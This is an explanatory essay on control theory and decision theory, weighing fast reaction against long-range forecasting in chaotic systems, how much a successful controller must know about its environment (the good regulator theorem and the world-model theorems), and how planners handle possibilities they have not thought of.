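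Engineers call this *predictor feedback*. *Simultaneous compensation of input delay and state/input quantization for linear systems* (2024) combines it with coarse measurements whose scale the controller can adjust. Fast reaction shortens the forecast a controller needs from the whole game to the length of its own delay, but some forecasting is still necessary. Even the controller with no delay had to be designed using the fact that errors grow fivefold.

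### The cost of weakness

Now suppose there is no delay, but the controller cannot make a correction larger than U. If the ball is a distance x from its path, the worst disturbance will leave it at least 5x − U + w away after the next step. This is less than x only if

x < (U − w)/4.

Beyond this distance, the controller cannot guarantee recovery, however well it chooses its corrections. If U is 21w, for example, the limit is 5w. The controller can bring a ball 4w from its path back to within w in one step. A ball 6w away may be 10w away after the next step, then 30w, then 130w. Lucky disturbances could save a ball just beyond the limit, but not one more than 5.5w away.

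Because a single disturbance can always leave the ball a distance w from its path, the controller needs a U of at least 5w to keep control permanently. Each step of delay multiplies the required strength by five. With a delay of two steps, a disturbance has grown to 25w when the correction arrives and would grow to 125w in the next step without it, so the controller needs a U of at least 125w.

Gwern's claim that speed can substitute for power is therefore correct here. A controller that reacts two steps sooner can be 25 times weaker. But if U is smaller than w, a run of disturbances in one direction will carry the ball away even if the controller responds instantly. Similarly, a boat that can do 5 kilometres an hour will drift downstream in an 8-kilometre-an-hour current, no matter how quickly its pilot reacts.

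### Reflexes and planning together

People ride bicycles and catch balls with nerves that are slow compared with electronics. In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) used a game based on mountain biking to study how people manage this. Four people used a steering wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen. In some rounds a motor jerked the wheel to imitate bumps, in some the trail turned sharply, and in others both happened.

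The players could see turns coming and plan for them, but could only react to bumps. When they faced both, their errors were roughly the sum of their errors from bumps alone and from turns alone. This suggests that a fast reflex and a slower planning process each handled its own part of the task without much interference. The researchers also delayed the steering by up to 0.4 seconds, gave players up to 0.8 seconds of extra warning, and made the steering coarser. The errors from delay and from coarse steering also roughly added up, as the theory predicted. The experiment is a modest test of the theory because it had only four participants and used a seated task that required no balancing.

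Delay also did less harm in this game than it would in pinball. A rider who is ten centimetres off the trail stays ten centimetres off until something else happens, so a = 1. Three steps of total delay then cause an error of 3w instead of 31w.

The eyes have the same division of labour. A reflex that keeps the view steady when the head moves takes about 10 milliseconds, while following a moving object takes about 100. Readers can test this on themselves. A hand waved from side to side in front of a still head starts to blur at one or two cycles a second, but if the hand stays still and the head shakes, the blur starts only above about 20 cycles a second. The nerve for the reflex has about 20,000 thick, fast fibres, whereas the optic nerve has about a million thin, slow ones, which carry much more detail. Nakahira and colleagues argue that a body with limited space and energy does best with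 some nerves of each type.

Robots can benefit from the same arrangement. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* describes an experiment in which a four-legged robot had to place its feet on stepping stones. When both the planner and the fast controller enforced this rule, the robot didn't miss a stone in 140 steps. It failed five times when only the fast controller enforced the rule and six when only the planner did. Prediction and reaction can work better together than either does alone, even though Gwern is right that more of one often reduces the need for the other.

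### Controlling chaos with small nudges

Very little force may be enough to steer a chaotic system, because the system magnifies small pushes as it does small errors. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke turned this into a method in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). A chaotic system typically has many repeating patterns, called *periodic orbits*, that it would follow forever if nothing disturbed it. These orbits are unstable, so the system soon leaves any that it comes close to. The controller picks an orbit that suits its purpose, waits for the system to come near it, and then makes small adjustments to keep the system there.

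The digit-shifting process, which multiplies a number by ten and drops the digit before the decimal point, is a simple example. If the number is exactly 1/3, or 0.333…, it never changes, but any error grows tenfold at each step. Suppose a controller can shift the number by up to U at each step, and disturbances can shift it by up to w. If errors grow by a factor of a at each step, the controller is guaranteed to recover only from errors smaller than (U − w)/(a − 1). With a = 10, U = 0.001 and no disturbances, that limit is about 0.00011.

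The number is this close to 1/3 only about once in 4,500 steps, so the controller typically has to wait several thousand steps. It can then hold the number at 1/3 indefinitely. Nudges ten times as large would cut the wait to about a tenth. If there are disturbances, the largest nudge must be at least ten times the largest disturbance, or the controller will eventually fail to hold the number there.

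William Ditto and colleagues applied the method to a physical system in the same year, using small changes in a magnetic field to make a chaotically swaying metal ribbon move in a regular rhythm. Measurements of how the system behaves near the chosen orbit can give a controller enough information, so the method doesn't require a long forecast or a complete model of the system.

Gwern also argued that a chaotic system must be very insensitive in some places because it is so sensitive in others, so a controller can concentrate on the sensitive points. This is true of some systems but not all. The digit-shifting process magnifies errors tenfold whatever the number is, and Heninger's pinball magnifies them at least fivefold at every bounce.

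Gwern's reply also appeals to the mathematician John von Neumann, who hoped to use computers to control the weather. According to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, the physicist Freeman Dyson, describing von Neumann's idea from memory after hearing a talk at Princeton around 1950, put it as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." People often quote these words as von Neumann's own.

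As Dyson recalled the plan, computers would find the places where the atmosphere was unstable, and aeroplanes with smoke generators would warm or cool them slightly. Von Neumann expected this to be routine in the 1960s. Dyson thought it failed because a small push usually moves a chaotic system into another equally chaotic motion. This is a good objection to a single push, but Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method uses a long series of pushes, each based on a new observation.

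The atmosphere is much harder to control than a metal ribbon, mainly because of its size. Errors can grow in an enormous number of independent ways, and each one adds to the information a controller needs. Aeroplanes could also reach only a small part of the atmosphere at a time. The plan may still be possible in principle, but control of simple chaotic systems is weak evidence that anyone could carry it out.

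### When a long-range forecast is worth having

The value of a long-range forecast depends on how much it costs to change course later. The courier can choose a £20 cargo bike, with a 30 per cent chance of £100 of rain damage, or a £60 van. A perfect forecast a month ahead would cut the average cost from £50 to £32.

Now suppose the courier can switch to the van the evening before, when the forecast is reliable, for a £10 fee. The courier books the bike and switches if rain is coming. The average cost is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (60 + 10) = £35, so a perfect forecast a month ahead would save only another £3. The month-ahead forecast becomes more valuable as the fee rises. Once the fee reaches £60, switching no longer saves money, and the month-ahead forecast is worth £18 again.

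Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, studied this question for decisions that people can keep adjusting. In their model, which Millner and Heyen circulated as a working paper in 2018, a decision-maker tries to match a changing target. It might be a firm adjusting its output to changing prices. In each period, the firm loses half the square of the gap between its output and the best output, and pays a cost of

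½α(change in output)².

The number α measures how expensive it is to adjust output. Because the cost depends on the square of the change, raising output by ten units at once costs 50α, while raising it by one unit in each of ten periods costs 5α. A long-range forecast can therefore save money by letting the firm start early.

In Millner and Heyen's model, a firm receives new forecasts every period, and their accuracy can vary with how far ahead the forecast is for. If adjusting output is free, short-range forecasts are perfect substitutes for long-range ones, because the firm can wait and then move straight to the best output. They found that short-range accuracy can remain much more important even when adjustment is expensive, the distant future is very uncertain and the firm cares a great deal about that future. A forecast for ten periods ahead is useful now, but the firm will have nine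 more chances to improve it before that period arrives.

The result depends on the assumption that targets in different periods are independent, so learning about one year doesn't help predict the next. This assumption is meant to separate the value of short-range and long-range forecasts, but many real quantities are correlated over time. The model also assumes that the firm can always change its output at some cost, and that its choices don't affect the target. It therefore gives no reason to ignore long-range forecasts when a decision is final.

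### Where fast reaction fails

A fast controller can still fail if the problem grows a lot before its actions take effect. Suppose infections double every three days and a new measure takes twelve days to slow them. The outbreak will grow 16-fold in the meantime, even if officials act within an hour of seeing the figures. They need to act before the numbers look serious, which requires a forecast. If infections doubled only once a year, they would rise by just over 2 per cent in twelve days and the delay would hardly matter.

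Fast reaction also fails when the controller cannot detect the problem. A crack inside an aircraft part can grow for years without affecting how the aeroplane flies, and the part may break before the pilot notices anything. The airline needs either an inspection that reveals the crack or a rule to replace parts before cracks usually become dangerous. Under the data-rate theorem, a controller must receive information about every error that grows by itself, and fast data about one error does not help it correct another. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related limit on how much extra uncertainty a controller can remove with each bit it observes.

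Some controllers detect a problem in time but are too weak to stop it. A hurricane, for example, may be too powerful to divert even if it is tracked perfectly. Gwern suggests intervening elsewhere, such as by changing taxes and insurance decades in advance so that fewer people build homes on exposed coasts. This relies more on foresight than on speed, because it requires planning far ahead and knowing roughly how often hurricanes strike each coast, though not predicting any particular hurricane.

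Finally, some decisions allow no correction. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of Millner and Heyen's work, gives the example of farmers choosing a crop. They cannot change it two months later if the weather turns out badly, so they need good information about the whole season when they plant. The launch in Heninger's idealised pinball game also allows no correction, and neither does any action that leads to a trap, a state from which good outcomes cannot be reached. Someone who has only one chance to act must rely on a forecast, long-run frequencies, or a choice that works reasonably well whatever happens, such as a crop that can survive both drought and heavy rain.

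## How much a successful controller must know

The controller that kept a pinball near its path did not have to forecast the disturbances, but its designer had to know that errors grow fivefold at each bounce. If every successful controller depends on knowledge like this, then an agent that succeeds in a complicated world must have an accurate model of it, and any limit on what the agent can learn also limits how well it can succeed. Theorems on whether success requires such knowledge reach different conclusions because they are based on different requirements for the controller.

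### What a bit of observation can do

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a quantity is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain outcome has none, and the courier's one-in-ten chance of a jam has about 0.47. The *mutual information* between X and another quantity C is the average amount by which learning C reduces the entropy of X:

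I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X|C).

Here H(X|C) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, for someone who knows C. A traffic report that is right 80% of the time gives the courier about 0.10 bits of information about the jam.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, used these quantities to limit what a controller can achieve. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the controller's choice. Then

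H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy that any available action could achieve without observation, from any starting distribution. Each bit the controller observes can therefore remove at most one further bit of uncertainty.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip the switch or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller cannot reduce the lamp's one bit of entropy, because a flipped lamp is still equally likely to be on or off. If it can see the lamp, it can flip the switch whenever the lamp is on and otherwise leave it alone. The lamp then always ends up off, so one bit of observation has removed one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it supplies only 0.53 bits of information. The lamp then ends up on one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the controller has again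 removed as many bits as it observed.

In the proof, a controller that has made an observation is equivalent to one that cannot observe but starts with less uncertainty. Its action can reduce the remaining uncertainty by at most ΔH_open, so any reduction beyond that must come from the observation.

In chaotic systems, ΔH_open can be negative, because uncertainty grows whatever the controller does. Touchette and Lloyd simulated Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method on the logistic map, a simple chaotic process. In one setting, uncertainty grew by a factor of about 1.5 per step. By the theorem, the controller could then confine the state to an interval no narrower than 1.5 times the sensor's smallest division. The simulated controller came close to this limit but did worse when the sensor had random noise. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Jean-Charles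 Delvenne and Henrik Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to a broader class of costs.

In 2025, researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies what goal-directed systems must have in common, proposed using the theorem in reverse. If a controller removes more entropy than any unobservant controller could, an onlooker can infer that its actions carry information about the state. The inference gives only a minimum amount of information. Suppose a computer picks one of eight three-digit binary codes at random and resets it to 000 if a player enters the same code. A player who sees the first two digits and guesses that the third is 1 removes about 1.45 of the 3 bits of entropy. Guessing blind can remove up to 1 bit from some starting distributions, so an onlooker could infer only about 0.45 bits of information, although the player used 2.

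Even a large amount of mutual information with the present state does not give a controller a model that can forecast future states. The lamp's controller has complete information about whether the lamp is on now, but it may have none about who will switch it on next or when.

A controller can also produce low entropy while failing. If its sensor were always wrong, it would leave the lamp on every time, and the final entropy would be zero, just as it was when the lamp always ended up off.

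### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, the title of a paper by Conant and Ashby (1970), is often quoted and appears to settle how much a controller must know. Their theorem concerns a regulator and a system that jointly determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

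The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes acts in a way that leads to one outcome and sometimes in a way that leads to another. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal.
2. An optimal regulator may therefore vary its actions in a given state only if they all lead to the same outcome. Picking one of them and always using it makes the regulator simpler and no worse.

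The regulator's action is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby called this function a model. The researcher John Wentworth complained that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any he had seen in mathematics. A model usually means something that reconstructs a system's variables and structure from evidence. A function need not do this and may even be constant. If the lamp had a button that always turned it off, a regulator that pressed the button every time, without checking the lamp, would satisfy the theorem. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* notes that the mathematician John Baez also got stuck on the paper and worked out his own version of what the theorem should be.

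It is also unclear how the theorem applies to ordinary feedback. In the discussion of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader objected that a thermostat measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome, rather than the weather that disturbs it. Others replied that one could apply the theorem by dividing time into short steps. Conant and Ashby distinguished regulators that respond to an error from those that respond to its cause. A cow generates more heat when its blood cools, but its skin can also detect an icy wind and trigger heating before the blood temperature falls. Conant and Ashby considered responding to errors inferior because some error must occur before the regulator can act.

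But responding to causes can require much more knowledge. The reader who raised the objection listed what a heating system with no indoor thermometer would have to know: the outside temperature, how well the walls conduct heat, the heater's power, the temperature of the adjoining rooms, and how much heat the people and pets give off. A thermostat only has to measure the indoor temperature, though it lets that temperature swing slightly.

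Two later results come closer to the slogan. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* covers regulators with imperfect knowledge of their environment. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds the condition that the regulator must compress its observations before it learns which of many goals it will face. If the possible goals are varied enough, the best compressed record has to preserve the probabilities of the system's states given the observations. This record is a model in a much more ordinary sense, and the regulator needs it because it doesn't yet know its goal.

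Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can still interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having a model. This interpretation may help the observer, but it is not evidence that the agent could use the model for anything else.

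### The internal model principle

The control engineers Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham stated the internal model principle in 1976. According to the principle, a controller that cancels a persistent disturbance completely by responding to errors, and keeps doing so if the system's properties change slightly, must contain a part that can generate the same pattern as the disturbance. This is more specific than Wikipedia's description of the principle as the good regulator theorem restricted to systems governed by ordinary differential equations.

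Suppose a steady hill slows a car on cruise control by 1 km/h every second, and each second the controller adds back half of the current shortfall in speed. The car settles 2 km/h below its target, where the correction balances the slope's effect. An engineer can remove this error by making the controller also respond to a running total of past shortfalls. The total stops changing only when the shortfall is zero, and it then supplies a constant push that cancels the slope's effect, however steep the hill is.

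The running total works because it can hold a constant value, and the disturbance is constant. On evenly spaced rolling hills, the running total would leave a regular error, and the controller would need a part that oscillates at the same rate as the slope. The controller doesn't need a map of the road in either case. The principle requires a model of the disturbance's pattern only when the controller has to remove the error completely. The random disturbances in the pinball example had no pattern to copy, so the best controller could only keep the error small.

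### Adapting to a changed environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that have to keep making good decisions when something in their environment changes. The agents learn what has changed but have no chance to practise. For instance, a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain drug has to work out what the patients' symptoms now mean.

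"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that, for almost all decision problems of the type it studies, an agent that makes the best choice after every change in a specified set must have learned which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. The changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting its value, and doing either at random with given odds. The proof finds the odds at which the agent's choice switches.

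The courier can illustrate the method. Route B is quicker on average once the chance of a jam on route A exceeds one in four. Suppose an experimenter can arrange football matches and cause jams, and tells the courier the odds in advance:

1. The experimenter cancels all matches and causes a jam with probability s. The courier switches to route B when s passes one in six. If p is the ordinary chance of a jam on a day without a match, then s + (1 − s)p = 0.25 at that point, so p = 0.1.
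2. The experimenter stops causing jams and holds a match with probability m. The courier switches when m passes one half. If q is the chance of a jam on a match day, then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5q = 0.25, so q = 0.4.

The experimenter has learned that matches cause jams, and how often, just by watching which road the courier takes. If the courier always chooses the best road, these figures are the true frequencies as well as the courier's beliefs.

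When the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly optimal choices after these changes.

The result assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment, as when one courier's choice of road has no effect on the traffic. It also requires the agent to make good decisions across a very large set of changes, which no doctor or courier does. And it covers only variables that affect the objective, directly or through others, so the courier doesn't need to know who wins the match.

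### Pursuing many goals

In a later paper, *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) held the environment fixed and varied the goals. They were responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's old argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. These assumptions exclude irreversible mistakes and possibilities missing from the list of states. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's *depth* is its number of steps. A world model here is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state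 leads to a given next state.

An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that if this holds for all goals up to depth n, anyone can recover each P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method gives the agent two ways to meet a goal. Suppose a robot pulls a drawer that sometimes sticks. It succeeds if the drawer opens at most r times in a fixed number of pulls, or if it opens more than r times, but the robot must commit to one of these options with its first action. As r rises, a competent robot switches from the second option to the first near the expected number of openings, so an observer can use the switching point to estimate the probability that the drawer opens.

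Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, found a simpler set of goals. Suppose the robot must choose between having the drawer open on the next pull and having it stick three times in a row, and it chooses the sticking. When the requirement rises to four times in a row, it chooses the opening. If the robot always picks the likelier option, the chance p that the drawer opens must satisfy

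(1 − p)³ ≥ p ≥ (1 − p)⁴,

which puts it between about 0.276 and 0.318. Two choices have been enough to estimate it fairly well.

For an event with a true probability of 0.3, Richens and colleagues' formula gives these maximum errors:

| Greatest depth of goal | Agent does as well as possible (δ = 0) | Half as well (δ = 0.5) | A tenth as well (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
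| 101 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.065 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.020 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must still have an accurate model if its goals are long enough, except when it comes to rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, even a perfect agent at depth 101 can have a model that is off by up to 0.0045, more than four times that probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard while treating some rare events as impossible.

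Agents that look only one step ahead need no such model. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent, even when optimal, put no limits on what the individual probabilities could be. To light a bulb on the next step, for example, an agent only has to know which of two buttons is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether their chances are 60 and 50 per cent or 6 and 5 per cent.

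In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The average error in the recovered models still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for an accurate model to be recovered from an agent, at least in small environments.

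Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent cannot fully see. In the second extension, the goals concern the true states, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. With no deadline, it can do as well as possible on the test goals by making one informed choice at the start and then moving at random. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need a true model. For instance, if every state looks the same, the best behaviour doesn't depend on how the states change.

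Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and that nobody can guarantee good performance on long tasks where such a model cannot be learned. This is a strong argument that general competence requires knowledge, but a weaker argument that chaos prevents such competence, because the model consists of one-step probabilities rather than long-range forecasts. In the digit-shifting process, an observer who sees only the first digit of a random starting number can have a perfect model, in which each of the ten digits is equally likely to come next. Yet no agent that sees only the first digit can predict the next one better than chance.

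### Modelling only what affects a choice

Many AI designers don't aim for a complete model of the world. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. MuZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess, Go and video games, plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, good moves and the likely final result, but doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen.

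In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues formalised this idea as *value equivalence*. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and ways of valuing outcomes, if an agent calculates the same values when planning with either one. The agent can therefore use the simpler model without any loss.

Gwern's example of a choice between a sure reward and a chaotic alternative is an extreme case of how little a controller may need to know. Suppose one lever always pays £10, and another starts a chaotic machine that pays between nothing and £10. Every model of the machine that respects this limit leads to choosing the first lever, so an agent that wants as much money as possible needs to know nothing else about the machine.

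The agent needs to know more when its task varies. If the sure payment can be any amount up to £10, the agent must know the machine's average payment to choose well every time. An observer could find that average by lowering the sure payment until the agent switched levers. If the agent may also have to obtain at least £3, at least £7 or any other minimum, it must know how likely the machine is to pay at least each amount. It then knows the whole distribution of payments, but it still doesn't have to predict any single payment.

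Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that as the set of policies and values grows, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. Value equivalence is therefore compatible with the world-model theorems. An agent with one narrow task can ignore most of its environment, but each new kind of task may require it to know something it previously ignored.

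Longer goals require more accuracy for a different reason. Suppose an agent can use either of two methods at every step of a task, and one works 99 per cent of the time and the other 98 per cent. If the task has one step, choosing the worse method reduces the agent's chance of success by about 1 per cent. If it has a hundred steps that must all succeed, the better method succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the worse one 13 per cent, so the same mistake reduces the chance of success by almost two thirds. To stay close to the best possible result on the longer task, the agent must be able to tell the two methods apart.

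A controller whose environment changes must also know what causes what. A courier who often hears car horns during jams can use them as a warning without knowing which causes the other. That knowledge matters once the city bans horns, because silence no longer means the road is clear. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

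These theorems measure success against the best any agent could do, which may still be poor. In the hundred-step task, an agent with a perfect model always chooses the better method, so its failure rate as Richens and colleagues define it is zero, but it still fails to finish the task 63 times in 100.

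## Possibilities the planner has not thought of

The world-model theorems of Richens and colleagues assume a fixed list of states that covers everything that can happen. In an open environment, the planner has to draw up the list itself. The first premise of the argument that capable planners rarely err is that the planner foresees the ways its plan can fail, which requires the list to be nearly complete.

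### Small worlds, unmeasured chances and missing possibilities

Leonard Savage, who gave the rule of maximising expected utility its standard foundation, did not think anyone could apply it to everything at once. In Savage's best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth. The cook considers two states (the egg is good or rotten) and three actions (break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away). Savage called a simplified problem like this a *small world*. Each of its states combines many states of the *large world* (Savage's term was "grand world"), a description that omits nothing the decision-maker cares about. The state "the egg is good", for example, applies whether or not the bowl is cracked. The simplification does no harm if the omitted details would not change the choice, but the cook cannot check this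 without looking outside the small world. Savage had no general test for a good small world and thought choosing one was a matter of judgement and experience.

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished chances that people can measure from chances that they cannot. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst but knows from long experience what share will, and can treat the loss as a regular cost. Someone starting a new kind of business has no such experience to draw on. Knight called the first case risk and reserved "uncertainty" for the second, but in both cases the person has the possibility in mind.

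Unawareness differs from uncertainty because the planner never considers the possibility when deciding. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection.

A possibility the planner has not thought of differs from one it considers improbable, as the courier's choice of route shows. Route A takes 36 minutes on average and route B always takes 45. Suppose route A takes 240 minutes if the bridge is closed.

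| What the courier thinks about a closed bridge | Mean time on route A | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| It happens one day in 200 | 37 minutes | Route A |
| It happens somewhere between never and one day in 20 | 36 to 46 minutes | Unclear |
| The courier has never thought of it | 36 minutes | Route A |

The couriers in the first and last rows both choose route A, but the last would choose it however much harm a closure did, because that courier has never thought of a closure. The first courier's choice depends on the harm. If the parcel were so urgent that a closure did as much harm as a 3,000-minute delay, the first courier's average for route A would rise to 51 minutes, and that courier would switch to route B.

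The two couriers also respond differently to evidence. Suppose a stack of traffic cones beside the bridge is a hundred times as likely when a closure is coming as on other days. The first courier sees the cones and raises their estimate of the chance of a closure from one in 200 to about one in three. The other courier sees them too but still expects to take 36 minutes.

Steele and Stefánsson's definition deliberately covers both lapses of attention and missing concepts. Greater ability should help a lot with lapses, since a planner that thinks longer and remembers more will overlook fewer familiar things. Missing concepts are harder to overcome. Early industrialists could not have allowed for a global greenhouse effect, because the necessary science did not exist. Many cases lie in between, such as Steele and Stefánsson's example of a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to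 control prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The conservationist considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and not whether it might become a pest itself.

Planners who overlook some possibilities can still choose well. In the 1920s Australia released a moth to control invasive prickly pear, and it destroyed most of the cactus, though some other species imported to control pests did serious harm. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, nobody involved was thinking about climate change, which now looks like one of the best reasons to choose hydropower over coal.

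### Why "something else" has no definite likelihood

A planner who suspects that a list of possibilities is incomplete can add one more entry, "something else". Philosophers call this a *catch-all* hypothesis. It lets the probabilities of all the entries add up to one, but its own probability is hard to update when evidence arrives, because the planner has to estimate how likely that evidence would be under a hypothesis with no specified content.

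To update by Bayes's rule, a planner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by its *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the courier gives a probability of 0.88 to a clear road, 0.10 to a jam and 0.02 to "something else", and then finds route A strangely empty. A clear road is this empty one day in ten, and a jammed road never is. If "something else" is a closed bridge, the likelihood of an empty road might be 0.9, which would raise the probability of "something else" from 2 per cent to 17 per cent. If it is a burst water main that diverts traffic onto route A, the likelihood might be 0.01, which would lower the probability to 0.2 per cent. The courier cannot calculate the likelihood for "something else" as a whole, because it is an average over all such causes, weighted by how probable each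 one is, and the courier knows neither the causes nor their probabilities.

The planner also cannot prepare a specific response to the catch-all "something else", whereas it can plan a detour in case a bridge is closed or a phone call in case an address is wrong.

Steele and Stefánsson raise a more basic objection. To understand "all the other ways the world might be", the planner would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, which it lacks. The philosopher Chloé de Canson takes the opposite view, that a rational agent should always leave some probability for possibilities it cannot yet describe. Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest version, a *subjective catch-all*, which stands for a broad class of possibilities that the agent suspects it has missed and may later be able to name. They consider this quite ordinary. For example, a commuter can prefer driving to cycling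 because of the chance of "some unusual road incident" without working out whether it would be a collision or a flock of swooping magpies.

### What a catch-all can justify

Some precautions work against many causes of failure, so a planner can choose them without identifying any particular cause. One is to keep a reserve. Suppose a courier's log of 400 deliveries shows eight delays from causes the courier had never considered, six of them shorter than half an hour. Leaving half an hour early for every delivery would have prevented those six late deliveries and taken 200 hours, or about 33 hours per late delivery prevented. The reserve is worth having if a late delivery does more harm than losing 33 hours. The courier can work this out without knowing what the next surprise will be, as long as future surprises resemble past ones in frequency and size.

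Another precaution is to prefer steps that the planner can reverse. A road with an exit every kilometre lets the courier turn off, whatever is blocking the way ahead.

A planner can also watch for signs that its model is wrong. Suppose the courier normally passes the park after about 10 minutes on a clear road and about 30 in a jam, and that in either case the chance of passing it between 15 and 22 minutes is at most 1 per cent. A courier who passes it after 18 minutes has good reason to stop and ask what is happening. This check uses only the likelihoods of the listed hypotheses, so it avoids the problem with the catch-all. It would cause at most about three false alarms in 300 trips. But it would miss any surprise that looks normal at first, such as a closed bridge at the far end of an otherwise ordinary road.

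A catch-all for unforeseen cases can even be a reason not to act. Steele and Stefánsson's example is solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere. Suppose a policy-maker gives the foreseen cases a total probability of 95 per cent, and thinks that acting would be 10 units better than abstaining in each of them but 300 units worse in the unforeseen cases. The expected gain from acting is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5, so the policy-maker should abstain. If acting were only 150 units worse in the unforeseen cases, the expected gain would be +2.

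The answer therefore depends on a number that nobody can measure directly. Steele and Stefánsson think the policy-maker can estimate it from how earlier technological surprises turned out. Karni and Vierø (2016) also let a decision-maker assign a utility to consequences that they cannot imagine and that may not exist, though Steele and Stefánsson read this utility as a measure of how much the person likes being surprised. On either view, abstaining also has a catch-all, because a warming planet may bring surprises too. Only the difference between the two catch-alls matters to the choice, so "something might go wrong that nobody has thought of" is not by itself a reason to prefer inaction.

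### Updating after a discovery

Bayes's rule describes how to rule possibilities out, but a planner that discovers a closed bridge needs to add one. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this. They define a state by the consequence that each available action would have. A courier with two routes and two possible consequences (on time or late) therefore has 2² = 4 states. If the courier discovers a third consequence, such as losing the parcel, there are 3² = 9 states, made up of the four old ones and five new ones. If the courier instead discovers a third route, each old state splits into two, giving 2³ = 8.

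Karni and Vierø's examples of new consequences include Columbus's voyage, which could have been expected to reach India or fail, but instead reached a continent unknown to Europeans. They also discuss new links between known things. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water.

When new states join the list, the old ones give up probability in proportion to what they had. If P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then for any two of the old possibilities A and B,

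P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

The courier first assigned a probability of 0.9 to a clear road and 0.1 to a jam. If the courier now assigns 0.02 to a closed bridge, the other two fall to 0.882 and 0.098, and a clear road is still nine times as likely as a jam. When the courier splits a possibility into more specific ones, their probabilities add up to its original probability.

The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. It also assumes that the discovery reveals nothing about the old possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relaxed this assumption by letting a discovery rule out some of the old possibilities.

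Steele and Stefánsson argue that the assumption often fails in other ways. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you suspect an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for you. Suppose you first gave an affair a probability of 0.8 and an innocent friendship 0.2, and you now give the party 0.5. The ratio of affair to friendship should not stay at four to one, because the party is a form of innocent friendship. If the other half of your probability keeps its old proportions, the probability of an affair falls to 0.4 and that of friendship, including the party, rises to 0.6.

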